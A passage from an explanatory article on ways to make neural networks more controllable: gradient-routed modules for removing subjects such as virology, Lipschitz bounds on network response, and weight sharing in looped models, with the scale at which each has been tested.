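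The team compared this with the most reliable known method, training a separate model on data without the subject. They measured the compute ratio, which is 0.6 if a model predicts text on a subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. In a small test with children's stories, text on one removed topic had a ratio of 0.61 with modules and 0.65 with filtered data. Retained topics averaged about 0.95 with either method. The ratio can be well above zero even when removal succeeds, because predicting any text depends largely on general knowledge of language.

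In models of 800 million parameters, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run gave about the same results as five runs on filtered data, with at most 10 percent more active MLP parameters. The removed capabilities were harder to restore with a little more training than those removed by unlearning, which alters a finished model. When half the training text had no subject labels, modules did much better than filtering (0.60 against 0.85 on removed subjects). Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specializes in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates the same module.

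This restriction makes a network more controllable but not much easier to understand. The modules' internal features can be as tangled as those of any MLP, and the main network can learn part of a restricted capability from related material. Roland and colleagues warn that cleanly separating harmful capabilities from useful ones may be impossible where they overlap substantially. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

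Dividing a network into clusters with few connections between them does not ensure that each cluster has a separate function. Roland and colleagues cite an experiment in which Golechha and colleagues trained networks to form such clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not specialize more in particular tasks.

### Limits on the network's response

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function f has the bound K if, for any two inputs,

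‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

With a bound of 10, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 1. If the bound covers only the layers after a certain point, it limits the effect of steering there in the same way. When layers run in sequence, their bounds multiply:

| Bound per layer | 12 layers | 48 layers | 192 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 97 | 89 million |
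| 2 | 4,096 | 281 trillion | 6 × 10⁵⁷ |

The last row matters because of residual connections. Even if f has a bound of 1, x + f(x) can double a difference. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) f(x)

where N is the number of layers. This has a bound of 1 if f does. They also removed normalization, rescaled attention, which has no overall bound in its usual form, and limited the weight matrices after every update.

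A transformer with 145 million parameters and an overall bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required looser limits on the weights and four times as much training text. The overall bound then rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

Such a bound describes the worst case at every layer at once, and real inputs seem to stay far from it. The largest activation in a sample of text was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the ordinary one. Low bounds are also more practical in shallow networks. A small image classifier with a bound of 15 was as accurate as one with a bound of 7,619, and small changes to its images were less likely to make it misclassify them.

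A bound limits the size of an effect without explaining it. For instance, rotating a state preserves all distances, so its bound is 1, but it can spread a feature that had its own coordinate across all the coordinates.

In a looped network, a bound below 1 on each pass can give a guarantee that doesn't weaken with depth. If each pass shrinks differences in the state to at most 0.9 times their size, and a change to the injected input adds at most its own size to the difference at each pass, the total effect is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, times the size of the change, however many passes the network runs. Parcae's constraint doesn't provide this guarantee because it covers only the linear part of the update.

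### Weight sharing as a restriction

A looped model must use the same weights on every pass, which leaves fewer weights to explain. Ouro-2.6B, for example, runs its 48 layers four times, so its 192 virtual layers share 48 layers of weights. Blayney and colleagues found similar attention patterns across passes, which suggests that an explanation of a layer on one pass often helps to explain it on the next.

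But the restriction applies only to the weights, which can still do different things on different passes. Wu, Hu and Zhang made the same block take either one or two steps along a path by changing its input state. Researchers who label a feature or a component on one pass therefore have to check the label on the others. There may be less to explain than in an ordinary model with 192 separate layers, but not necessarily only a quarter as much.

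Sharing also makes edits to the weights less selective. Take the loop

h(t+1) = a · h(t) + 1

with a = 0.5 and a state that has settled at 2. If a developer raises a to 0.6, the state moves to 2.20, 2.32, 2.39 and 2.44 over four passes. If each pass had its own factor and the developer changed only the first, the state would go to 2.20 and then back through 2.10 and 2.05 to 2.03. The shared edit has a much larger final effect. That is useful if the developer wants to change what every pass does, but harmful if the same weights do something else on another pass.

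Sharing weights can also reduce performance. The fully looped model that Kapl and colleagues tested did far worse on math word problems than an ordinary model of the same effective depth. Adding unshared layers at both ends helped but left more weights to explain.

### The scale of the tests

If the report about GPT-6 Astra is correct, weight sharing may be the only one of these restrictions used in a frontier model, and developers adopt it for performance rather than clarity. Researchers have tested the others on far smaller models. Developers of leading closed models rarely publish how large those models are, so the table uses a trillion parameters as a reference, a scale at which Moonshot AI has trained, according to Newhouse and colleagues.

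| Restriction | Size of the largest model | A trillion parameters is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights with readable circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | More than 10,000 times |
| Eight active neurons per MLP | About 43 million in the widest version, without embeddings | About 23,000 times |
| Lipschitz bounds | 145 million | About 6,900 times |
| Gradient-routed modules | 5 billion | 200 times |

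These ratios are rough because many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes sparse models with 416 million parameters in total, trained to choose steps in mathematical proofs. In the sparsest, 90 percent of the weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights.

Gradient-routed modules have the best evidence that they work at scale. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they stayed close to models trained on filtered data, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But the results at the two largest sizes come from only one model each.

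For models with sparse weights, computation is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse model of the same ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at current efficiency. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match frontier models. They propose building them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and looking for the same circuits in larger dense models. They also suggest using bridges to study only a narrow set of important behaviours in a frontier model, such as deception or refusal.
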